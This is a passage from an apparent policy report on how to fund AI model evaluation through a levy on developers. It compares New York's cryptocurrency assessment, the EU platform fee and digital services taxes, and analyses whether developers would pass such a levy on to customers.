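The department first adds up the hours its staff spend supervising the firms. It allocates half of these hours by how much virtual currency each firm holds for customers and half by how many transactions each handles in New York. For each measure, it sorts the firms into small, medium and large groups. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Section 102.2*, the small firms together receive 5 percent of the total hours on each measure, the medium ones 15 percent and the large ones 30 percent, and the firms in each group split its hours equally. The department then multiplies each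 firm's hours by an hourly rate that covers staff pay and a contribution to overheads. It divides the remaining costs equally among all the firms.

Suppose the supervisory hours cost $3 million, the remaining costs are $2 million, and there are 20 firms, of which 10 are small, 6 are medium and 4 are large on both measures. Each small firm would owe $30,000 for supervision, each medium firm $150,000 and each large firm $450,000. Splitting the remaining costs equally would add $100,000 per firm, for total bills of $130,000, $250,000 and $550,000.

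Within a size group, an extra sale doesn't change a firm's bill, so the charge is close to a lump sum. But if a medium firm grew just enough to count as large on both measures, its bill would rise from $250,000 to $460,000. The remaining medium firms would pay more, and the other large firms would pay less because five firms would now share their group's hours.

This formula could charge a medium-sized AI developer for more supervisory hours than a large one. Only a handful of AI developers are likely to owe New York's assessment, whereas 25 companies held the cryptocurrency licence in 2020, according to Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies*. If four of the developers counted as large and one as medium, each large developer would pay for 15 percent of the supervisory hours and the medium one for 30 percent. The department could avoid this by choosing the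 size ranges carefully. It said it would review the cryptocurrency ranges every year, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023).

The department sends each firm four quarterly bills based on the department's estimated budget, then a fifth that corrects for its actual spending. Under *Section 102.3* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, firms have 30 days to pay, and a firm that holds a licence for any part of a quarter pays for the whole quarter. If the department used the same system for AI, a developer would know its final cost only after the fiscal year ended on 31 March. That cost would depend partly on how many competitors had registered and how large they were.

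The department can also bill a firm separately for an examination or investigation of that firm alone, including the cost of any outside contractor. For AI, this would work like a fee per model tested. If a model needed a long investigation, only its developer would pay for it. But separate billing makes bills harder to predict. Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023), in *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*, object that the superintendent has discretion over separate bills and over the amount of overheads that firms must cover. They expect this to be a particular problem for new entrants, which have no past bills to go by. They also criticise the use of size to measure how much supervision a firm needs. A small developer with a dangerous model could similarly take up more of an AI regulator's time than a large one with a harmless model.

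New York might choose a different method. The statute that funds the department, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, has it charge insurers "pro rata" too, so section 1428 may be based more on the rules for insurers than on those for cryptocurrency companies.

### Profit and the EU's platform fee

A levy proportional to profit should have the least effect on prices. The price that gives a developer the highest profit also leaves it the most after the government takes a fixed percentage, so theory predicts that the owners bear the levy. This isn't quite true in practice, because reported profit doesn't deduct the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere. The levy therefore makes it slightly less attractive to invest shareholders' money. Multinational companies can also move profits on paper by transferring ownership of software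 and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues describe.

The bigger problem with a levy on profit in AI is that some developers don't make any. In the table, the conglomerate pays the entire $100 million, although the other two do most of the training.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. According to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them in proportion to each service's average number of monthly users. It also takes account of how long each service has been on the list of supervised services. Euronews (2025) reports that no provider has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit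 in the preceding financial year.

A platform that made no profit therefore owes nothing, however many users it has, and the others cover its share. Suppose three platforms have the same number of users and the Commission needs €60 million. Each would normally pay €20 million, but if one makes a loss, the other two pay €30 million each, provided their own limits allow it.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court, arguing that the method was unfair to profitable firms because it exempted loss-making platforms with many users (Catenaa, *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees*, 2025). Meta also complained that the Commission had used figures for the whole group instead of the subsidiary (TipRanks, *Meta, TikTok challenge EU supervisory tech fees, Reuters reports*). But if the Commission used only the subsidiary's figures, a company could lower its fee by moving profits from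 one subsidiary to another.

The General Court annulled both fee decisions on 10 September 2025 because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to set out its method for counting users. The method relied on data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, because the platforms' own figures were hard to compare. The court accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every platform. But the Commission had set out the method in an annex to each fee decision, and the law required a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. Because this point decided the case, the court did not rule on the profit limit.

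Neither Meta nor TikTok got its money back. The General Court kept the 2023 decisions in force until the Commission fixes the problem, for at most 12 months after each judgment becomes final, because it reasoned that a refund could have left the Commission without the money for supervision. The Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The TikTok judgment is also under appeal.

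Eleven cases about the fee were pending at the end of March 2026, including new ones from Google, Amazon and Zalando (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). The counting method was still in dispute in August (Brandstätter, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, 2026).

The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Platforms may be contesting the fee partly because it recurs every year and because exempting one platform raises what the others pay.

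They have continued to pay in the meantime. The Commission collected €54.8 million in 2025, all of it on time. It had charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, mainly because it hired later than planned and spent less on operations. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. New York's method corrects such errors sooner, in the final bill for the same year.

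OpenAI joined the platforms in August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOSE*, ChatGPT had 159 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The fee pays for supervising the service, not for testing the model, but the profit limit works in the same way. If OpenAI reports a worldwide loss for the preceding year, it will owe nothing, and Google and Meta will help pay for supervising ChatGPT.

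This limit would do more damage to an evaluation levy. The Commission had 24 services on its list at the end of 2025, many of them owned by very profitable companies, so it could spread one platform's share across many others. In the three-developer example, a limit of 0.05 percent of profit would reduce the specialist's and the newcomer's bills to zero and the conglomerate's to $15 million. Even if the conglomerate's whole group made $100 billion, it would owe at most $50 million, and the regulator would have to cut its testing by half or ask taxpayers for the rest.

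Loss-making developers may not need this protection. If the specialist loses $20 billion a year, a $40 million levy adds 0.2 percent to losses that its investors already cover. A limit based on revenue would still protect a developer with very few sales, without exempting a company that has tens of billions of dollars in revenue but spends even more.

### What the proposals for taxing AI say about bases

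Most writing on how to tax AI is about much larger charges than an evaluation levy. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harmful activities, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for regulation. An evaluation levy serves only the third purpose. Because it has to pay for testing, a base that companies can easily reduce is a weakness. A tax meant to reduce electricity use, by contrast, works when companies use less electricity, even though it then raises less money.

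Faivre and Cen also show that two similar tax bases can have different effects. A tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages its owner to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages the owner to keep demand steady. Either could lead companies to move their computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen add that the electricity used for AI is hard to separate from the rest when, for example, data from ordinary web searches later helps to train a model.

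Korinek and Lockwood (2025) ask how governments will raise money if AI reduces wages, and with them the revenue from taxing work. As Irwin and colleagues summarise their argument, governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption for as long as people remain the main consumers. Governments would need to decide how much to tax AI capital itself only in a more extreme future, in which AI systems both produce and consume most resources. The consumption tax should fall on final purchases and not on what businesses buy to produce something else, so that it doesn't discourage investment in AI. If a government taxed the model access that a contract-checking company buys, the company might use a more expensive method just because it was untaxed.

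By this standard, training compute and capital spending are the worst bases in the table, because a levy on either taxes investment directly. Revenue and tokens are also imperfect bases, since many customers are businesses. But the argument matters much less for a levy as small as an evaluation levy, because very few companies would change how they check contracts over a 0.05 percent charge.

Irwin and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposal for a token tax. A developer would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens, with business customers exempt. They prefer this to a tax on computing operations, which they think is more likely to discourage innovation. Because the tax would apply where people use the model, countries without data centres or AI companies of their own could also collect it. They don't estimate how much of the tax customers would bear, and they call for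 research on this.

The cloud company that runs the model would calculate the tax and report it to the government. It would first try to verify the developer's token count without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use for that type of model and, as a last resort, conduct an audit with full access. This assumes the cloud company has no reason to help the developer understate its tokens, which is doubtful if it has invested in that developer. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that is both cloud provider and developer, but that company would be verifying its own token count.

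A regulator with five developers to charge can bill them directly and doesn't need cloud companies to collect the money. It might still use the cloud companies' records to check what developers declare, particularly if the levy is based on compute or tokens.

If half of the $200 billion in the example came from final consumers and sales didn't fall, a 10 percent token tax would raise $10 billion a year, a hundred times as much as the evaluation levy. On a $20 subscription, the tax would come to $2, compared with one cent for the levy.

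## Would AI developers pass a levy on to cloud customers and users?

An evaluation levy would probably be tiny compared with the revenue of the companies paying it. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Anthropic's was running at about $80 billion a year at the end of October, according to Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's share-offering filing.

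The table compares three possible levies with this combined $130 billion. It also shows the percentage by which all prices would have to rise for customers to pay the whole levy, assuming they bought as much as before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $20 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). The Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month.

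| Annual levy | Share of revenue | Added to $4 of input tokens | Added to $20 of output tokens or a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.038% | 0.15 cents | 0.8 cents |
| $500 million | 0.38% | 1.5 cents | 7.7 cents |
| $5 billion | 3.8% | 15 cents | 77 cents |

These revenue figures are extrapolated from a short recent period. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Together, they would take in $108 billion a year at that rate, and using that total would make every figure in the table about a fifth larger. Including Google would make the table's figures smaller, but Google sells AI as part of so many other products that its AI revenue is hard to separate.

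The smallest levy in the table is close to the €54.8 million that the European Commission collected from online platforms in 2025. If New York's new office cost $5 million a year, a levy to cover that would add less than a tenth of a cent to a monthly subscription. The $5 billion levy is far more than any of the evaluation proposals would need.

Ability to pay looks very different when measured by capital spending. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites forecasts that the four largest American cloud companies will spend a combined total of more than $500 billion in 2026. At the 0.05 percent rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, they would owe about $250 million if all of that spending counted. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so it would have owed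 about $240,000 for a period in which its revenue was $16.3 billion. It would owe more if it carried out its plans to buy more of its own chips.

### How customers respond to prices

Most of the evidence on demand for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models and switch between them by changing one line of code. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter data to show that applications often use several models at once. Some new models took customers from competitors, while others mainly attracted new users. Fradkin concluded that the models differ enough for their developers to keep some power over prices.

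Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated price elasticities in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, so that differences between models couldn't explain differences in sales. Across 32,539 daily observations, a host that charged 1 percent more sold about 1.1 percent fewer tokens. Without controls for the model, the estimate was 0.55 percent, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers.

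Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts when a customer hasn't picked one. More importantly, the estimate measures how readily customers move between hosts, not how much less AI they would buy if every host charged more. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, but don't estimate it.

Zhang and colleagues compared 261 model versions on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026, adjusting for each version's capability, speed and developer. For a typical version, a 1 percent higher price went with about 0.7 percent less usage, an elasticity of about 0.7. This estimate is probably too low, because expensive versions may have advantages that the data miss. It also doesn't fit with profitable pricing, because a seller with an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, as the extra revenue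 from each remaining sale would more than make up for the lost sales.

Profit margins suggest a higher elasticity. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at about 44 percent in the second quarter. If Anthropic earns the same margin on each additional sale and sets prices to maximise its current profit, the price elasticity of demand it faces is about 1 ÷ 0.44, or 2.3. But a company that keeps prices low to win customers could have the same margin with a lower elasticity.

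A developer that raises its prices alone loses more customers than it would if all its competitors raised theirs too. In the type of demand model that Zhang and colleagues use, the size of this difference depends only on market shares, if customers who stay don't change how much they use:

developer's elasticity ÷ market elasticity = (1 − developer's share) ÷ share of outside options

Outside options are whatever customers can use instead of the models whose prices rise, including many open-weight models. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 30 percent of usage and outside options have 20 percent. The developer's elasticity is then 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5 times the market's. If the developer's elasticity were 2.3, the market's would be about 0.7. The lower figure applies to a levy on all the leading developers.

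OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own chatbot. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11 percent of business teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's Azure cloud gave more than 90 percent of their usage to one model.

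*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic. Businesses with important tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists look for cheap models. When a few dollars of model access saves a programmer an hour, an extra cent or two is very unlikely to matter. Most customers would therefore accept a small price rise, but how much of a levy a developer would choose to pass on also depends on the shape of the demand curve, which none of these studies measures.

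### A price rise that nobody would see

Developers rarely change the price of a model after releasing it. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in 1.8 percent of weekly observations for closed models and 5.5 percent for open-weight models. Developers mostly adjust prices by releasing new versions, so a levy would probably affect the next model's price before the current model's.

Developers could pass a levy on quickly by including it in the launch prices of new models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version typically lost half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks of its initial launch period. If new models' prices included the levy, most OpenRouter customers would be paying those prices within months.

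A levy passed on to customers would be almost impossible to detect, because prices would still fall, only slightly less than they otherwise would have. The price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71 percent a year, or about a third of a percent a day. If developers passed on the full cost, a $500 million levy would cancel out little more than one day of this decline, and a $5 billion levy about 11 days.

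### Costs, margins and computing capacity

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, the company spent 58 percent and made an operating loss of $567 million. These percentages don't give a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

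OpenAI is losing far more, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). It has still made "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Anthropic has also cut prices, and estimates that this reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

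If the two companies split a $500 million levy in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would owe about $308 million a year, or $77 million a quarter. Its recent price cuts cost nearly eight times as much. A company cutting prices that much to win customers could easily absorb the levy, or pass it on by making its next price cut slightly smaller.

Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. The company apparently needed more computing power than its cheaper long-term contracts supplied, which made additional customers more expensive to serve. Ritz's work suggests that rising marginal costs like these make it harder for competing sellers to pass on a levy.

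Developers would also struggle to pass the levy back to their suppliers in the next few years. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, much of it for computing power over many years. According to Tully, a filing in October listed $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and 70 percent of them by value could not be cancelled. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, it "must pay Google the difference", according to a passage quoted in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic therefore can't credibly threaten to buy less because of a levy, though it could bargain harder over new contracts.

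OpenAI depends heavily on one supplier, Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. In 2025, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Direct sales of model access

Usage charges brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They are the easiest prices to adjust, because a developer can set a new model's price in fractions of a cent. But a lump-sum levy would give the developer no reason to raise prices in this or any other sales channel, so investors would bear it unless the company was short of cash.

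A levy on revenue would have some effect on prices. Suppose it takes 0.38 percent of revenue, as in the $500 million example, and running costs are 56 percent of the price, in line with PitchBook's margin estimate. For $20 of output tokens, the levy would affect the price like a 4.3-cent increase in the $11.20 running cost. A single seller facing linear demand would raise the price by about 2 cents. With a constant demand elasticity of 2.3, the seller would raise it by 7.7 cents, the full cost of the levy. Customers might therefore pay between about a quarter of the levy and all of it.

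If developers instead split a fixed $500 million in proportion to revenue, Anthropic's marginal rate would be lower than its average rate. Anthropic has about 62 percent of the two companies' revenue, so the same calculation gives an increase of 0.8 to 3 cents.

Application companies would often be the first customers to pay more, and some of them can respond by moving to another developer. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. But a levy on both developers would give Spellbook little reason to switch.

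### Resale through cloud platforms

Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same on every cloud platform, probably because contracts require it. If Anthropic raised prices on its own service, prices on the cloud platforms would therefore probably rise too, so customers couldn't avoid the increase by switching resellers.

Cloud resellers' commissions make a levy on revenue more expensive to recover. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount a cloud customer pays as revenue, then records the cloud company's share as a marketing expense. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a 0.38 percent levy on the full $100 costs Anthropic 38 cents, or 0.48 percent of the $80 it keeps.

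If the cloud company took 20 percent of any price increase, Anthropic would have to raise the price by about 48 cents to recover the 38 cents. The customer's price would then rise by more than the levy, and the cloud company would gain about 10 cents before any loss of sales. Anthropic could avoid this by negotiating a lower commission, or lawmakers could charge the levy only on what the developer keeps.

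### Subscriptions

A developer is unlikely to raise a $20 subscription to $20.08 to recover subscribers' share of a $500 million levy, so investors would probably bear that share unless the developer tightened usage limits.

A $5 billion levy might be large enough to prompt a visible price increase. If the developer raised the price to the next round number, $21, the increase would exceed the levy on each subscriber's plan by 23 cents a month.

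Subscribers who exceed their plan's limits can pay for additional usage. A developer could pass on some of the levy by raising the price of that usage, and lighter users of the same plan would pay nothing extra. Subscriptions make up only 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could leave subscription prices unchanged and still pass on part of the levy through other charges.

### Free users and advertising

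More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some users on free or cheaper plans. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI's advertising business is "scaling rapidly". Anthropic sells no advertising, so its free users add to its costs but not to its revenue or to what it would owe under a levy on revenue.

OpenAI would owe the levy on its advertising revenue, but it might not be able to charge advertisers more. If it sells advertisements by auction, as Google does, the price depends on what advertisers bid, and the levy wouldn't make a click more valuable to them. OpenAI could show more advertisements, but if that were profitable, it would have a reason to do so even without the levy. Its investors would therefore bear most of the levy on this revenue.

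A lump-sum levy would put free users at risk of worse service only if OpenAI needed to save cash. OpenAI couldn't charge them without ending the free service, but it could give them fewer messages or a model that is cheaper to run.

### Negotiated contracts

About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each. Fully passing on a $500 million levy would cost the average customer in this group about $8,400 a year. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so each could owe millions and would have good reason to bargain over it.

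Under a fixed-price contract, the developer bears the levy until the contract ends. Business contracts commonly let the seller add sales tax to the agreed price, but that clause might not cover an evaluation levy, because the government would be charging the developer for oversight rather than taxing the sale. To pass the levy on, the developer would need a clause that covers regulatory fees or a general right to change its prices.

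For Anthropic, this protection may not last long. Its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it earned in the third quarter. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, according to Dina, so Anthropic could change their prices or lose them sooner. Large customers would probably bear part of a levy on revenue when they next negotiated, though less than small customers, who have to pay the listed price.

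Developers are most likely to pass a lump-sum levy on to customers in price negotiations, where a sales team might use the new cost to justify a smaller discount. A customer that could easily switch to another developer would have little reason to accept the smaller discount.

### Would investors absorb the cost?

Investors can afford a small levy. If Anthropic owed $308 million every year and investors discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, the levy would reduce the company's value by about $3.1 billion, or 0.2 percent of the $1.5 trillion at which it went public. OpenAI would owe about $192 million a year, compared with the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026.

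Another argument that investors would pay the levy is based on how these companies set prices. They keep list prices stable, sell subscriptions at round numbers and are cutting prices to win customers from each other. An executive deciding whether to cut a model's price by 20 or 30 percent is unlikely to think much about a cost of 0.38 percent.

The opposing argument is that companies with thin profits or losses cannot absorb a levy, so competition forces them to pass it on. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that fixed computing commitments could squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed, because its customers are free to leave. OpenAI is already having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. A company in this position might try to recover every new cost.

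A developer with an operating loss can still make money on each sale. If Anthropic's gross margin is around 44 percent, it can absorb a 0.38 percent levy on a sale and still have most of that margin left for research, training and other fixed costs. Raising prices is also harder, at least when customers can switch to a developer that doesn't pay the levy.

Thin profits matter more when a developer runs short of cash. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini. That would last almost three years at its expected 2026 rate of spending. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised $81 billion by selling shares. Neither company is close to having to raise prices to survive a levy of this size.

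Investors would probably bear most of the cost of a levy of up to about $500 million a year at first. Developers would then pass part of a revenue levy on to business customers when they priced new models and renewed contracts, while investors would still bear most of a lump-sum levy. A $5 billion revenue levy would be much more likely to affect prices, because 3.8 percent of revenue is large enough for managers to consider when setting them.

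### Cutting voluntary evaluation

A developer could also offset the levy by spending less on the outside testing it buys voluntarily. Suppose it spends $20 million a year on outside evaluators and then owes a $15 million levy. If it cuts its own spending by $10 million, the levy costs its investors only $5 million. Total spending on evaluation also rises by only $5 million. The evaluators that lose contracts bear part of the cost unless the new fund hires them.

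A levy alone doesn't give a developer with plenty of cash a reason to cut its own testing. Tests that were worth buying before are still worth buying if they find dangerous faults or reassure customers. The developer has a much stronger reason to cut if the levy pays for the same tests, because buying them again would add little. New York's assessment would replace less private testing than a common evaluation fund would, since it mainly pays officials to handle reports and write rules.

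Voluntary testing may also be hard to sustain because competitors don't have to match it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will place outside evaluators inside the company but will take its other proposed steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. A levy on every leading developer avoids this problem for the testing it funds, but a developer that does additional testing would still be at a disadvantage.

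Replacing private tests with levy-funded ones could speed up new releases. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation and safety work, and developers wait longer between releases when that cost is higher. If an annual levy paid for tests that developers had previously bought for each release, each release would cost them less. The model predicts that developers would then release more often, which would give the levy-funded evaluators more to test.

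To see whether developers were cutting back on outside evaluation, a regulator would need to know what they spent on it before the levy began. It could ask for spending figures when developers register and again each year. A regulator that looked only at spending could still miss cutbacks, because a developer might keep paying its evaluators while giving them less time or less access to its models.

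## Who paid when other industries were charged?

Governments and regulators have imposed charges similar to an evaluation levy on online platforms, stockbrokers, telephone companies and banks. Platforms, brokers and telephone companies often recover the money through a separate line on the customer's bill, but that line is weak evidence of who bore the cost.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue that a large online company earns from users in one country. Britain has charged search engines, social media and online marketplaces 2 percent since April 2020. The British tax applies to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from UK users, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). France, Italy and Spain charge 3 percent. The platform owes the tax, and very few platforms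 are large enough to pay it. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) reports that eighteen groups paid in Britain in the first year, and that five of them supplied about 90 percent of the money.

Amazon raised its sellers' fees soon after countries introduced digital services taxes. "We had no choice but to pass it down to selling partners," it told Tax Notes of the French tax. It then announced a 2 percent increase for UK sellers, according to the Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?*, and later added a 3 percent fee in Canada (Reevely 2025). The British tax covers the fees Amazon collects from other sellers but not its own retail sales. ITPro's *Amazon looks set to dodge UK Digital Services Tax* pointed out that this gave Amazon a price advantage over the sellers it hosts.

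Google adds its surcharge to advertisers' invoices as a separate line for each country. Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges* lists 2 percent for Britain and 5 percent for Austria, each equal to the local tax. In France, Google has charged 2 percent since May 2021, although the tax is 3 percent. It will raise the French surcharge to 3 percent in January 2027, according to *Google's Fees for International Ads Explained* (2026).

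Meta told advertisers that it had absorbed Europe's digital taxes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026). On 1 July 2026, more than six years after the British tax began, it started charging advertisers the full rate in six countries. In an example from Meta's email, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta is passing Europe’s digital taxes directly to advertisers*, an advertiser pays $103 for $100 of advertisements shown in Italy, before value-added tax. Anyone who studied Meta's invoices in 2021 would have concluded that it didn't pass the tax on.

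In 2020, Apple left App Store prices unchanged in Britain, France and Italy but began calculating developers' share from the price after tax, so developers received less on each sale unless they raised their prices. In Turkey, where the new tax was 7.5 percent, Apple raised the prices shoppers pay, according to 9to5Mac. The size of the tax may explain the difference, since it is awkward to raise the price of a 99 pence app by 2 percent.

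### Why a surcharge can mislead

Suppose an advertiser is willing to pay £100 in total for a set of clicks, and Google adds a 2 percent surcharge to the auction price. The advertiser can then bid only £98.04, which the surcharge brings to £100. If every advertiser lowers its bid in this way and Google sells as many clicks as before, the auction price falls by the amount of the surcharge. Google still collects £100 but owes £2 of it in tax, so it bears the whole tax even though the invoice shows the advertiser paying it.

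Advertisers might not cut their bids this precisely. Some set a monthly budget and never look at the surcharge, which Google adds on top. The British government's review does not estimate how much of the tax customers paid. It says some companies changed their prices to pass on part of the cost, and that spending on online advertising has kept growing. That growth is weak evidence about the tax, as the review partly acknowledges, because the market would have grown anyway.

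An often-cited French assessment, made before the tax took effect, predicted that consumers would bear about 55 percent of it, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent and the large internet companies 5 percent. Hebous and colleagues found that after countries adopted such taxes, imports of digital services fell relative to imports of other services. Buyers would respond this way if the taxes had raised prices, but the study doesn't show how the cost was split.

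### What Amazon's sellers and shoppers paid

The best measurements come from *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025), which traces the tax from Amazon to its sellers and from the sellers to shoppers.

For the first step, they collected 14 of Amazon's published price lists for storing, packing and delivering sellers' goods, covering December 2017 to February 2022. They compared fees in Britain, France, Italy and Spain with fees in countries that did not yet have the tax and in Germany, which never adopted one. On average, each percentage point of tax raised fees by 0.5 percent, so Amazon passed on about half of the tax. Without extra weight on the most common product types, the estimate doubled, which means Amazon passed on roughly all of it.

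The results also varied by country. Fees rose by about 2.5 percent in France and Spain, where the tax was 3 percent. In Italy the estimated increase was 1.6 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. British fees rose by 6.8 percent, more than three times the 2 percent tax, so another cost probably rose in Britain at the same time. In a 2026 revision, Langenmayr and Muddasani conclude that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries.

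For the second step, they compared prices for products sold by both Amazon and outside sellers, since only the outside sellers' fees are taxed. In the year after the tax began, outside sellers' prices rose relative to Amazon's by 2.6 percent in Spain, 2.2 percent in France, 1.7 percent in Britain and 0.8 percent in Italy.

These increases look large for such a small tax. On a typical British product costing about £13, the tax on Amazon's fees came to roughly 9 pence, but the price before value-added tax rose by 12 to 25 pence. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers rounded up to prices ending in 49 or 99, or that Amazon also raised fees the researchers could not observe. Anything else that pushed up Amazon's fees in Britain would also have raised sellers' prices, so the tax probably explains only part of the increase there. But the method could also understate the effect, because Amazon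 may have raised its own prices after competing sellers on its site raised theirs.

French and Spanish law fixes the price of new books, so sellers there could not easily pass on the higher fees. The study found no price increase for books in either country. In Britain, which has no such law, the prices of books and other products rose by similar amounts.

Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, found a lower figure for two Amazon marketplace fee increases unrelated to these taxes. Shoppers paid about 45 percent and sellers paid the rest. One likely reason is that the increases applied to only some products, so shoppers could switch to similar products with the old fee. A digital services tax, by contrast, raises fees for every outside seller, though it doesn't raise the costs of Amazon's own retail business.

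Surcharges have also fallen when taxes did. After Canada dropped its tax in 2025 under American trade pressure, Google removed its 2.5 percent Canadian fee, and Apple adjusted developers' proceeds to reflect the end of the tax, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple details new App Store taxes and price changes in select countries*. Apple's notice *Upcoming tax changes for podcasts* (2021) describes a similar change on a smaller scale when the effective rate of Italy's tax fell. By contrast, Benzarti found that European firms kept most of the benefit when governments cut value-added tax. A company that has attributed a charge to a specific tax may find it hard to keep the charge once the tax ends.

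### The fees that pay for regulating brokers

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, is the model for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. American investors who sell shares usually help pay for both FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), though the law doesn't require them to pay either.

Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act requires the stock exchanges and FINRA to pay the SEC a fee based on the value of the securities sold. The exchanges and FINRA recover it from brokers under their own rules, and brokers commonly recover it from customers. FINRA also charges brokers a trading activity fee on each sale, which in 2024 and 2025 was $0.000166 per share, up to $8.30 per trade. Brokers may absorb both fees, but many list them on the customer's trade confirmation.

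For most of that time, the Section 31 rate was either $27.80 per million dollars of sales or zero. At the higher rate, a customer who sold 200 shares at $50 each would owe 28 cents for Section 31 and 3 cents for the trading activity fee, which together are about 0.003 percent of the $10,000 sale.

In late 2019, the big American retail brokers cut their commissions on online share trades to zero, but they have kept charging customers the much smaller regulatory fees. Collecting a few cents from each sale costs a broker almost nothing because the rate is published and billing is automated. The broker can also truthfully say that it is passing on a regulator's fee.

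A broker can make a small profit on these fees by rounding them up. If the customer sells only ten of the $50 shares, the two fees come to about 1.4 cents and 0.2 cents. A broker that rounds each up to the next cent collects 3 cents, almost twice what it owes.

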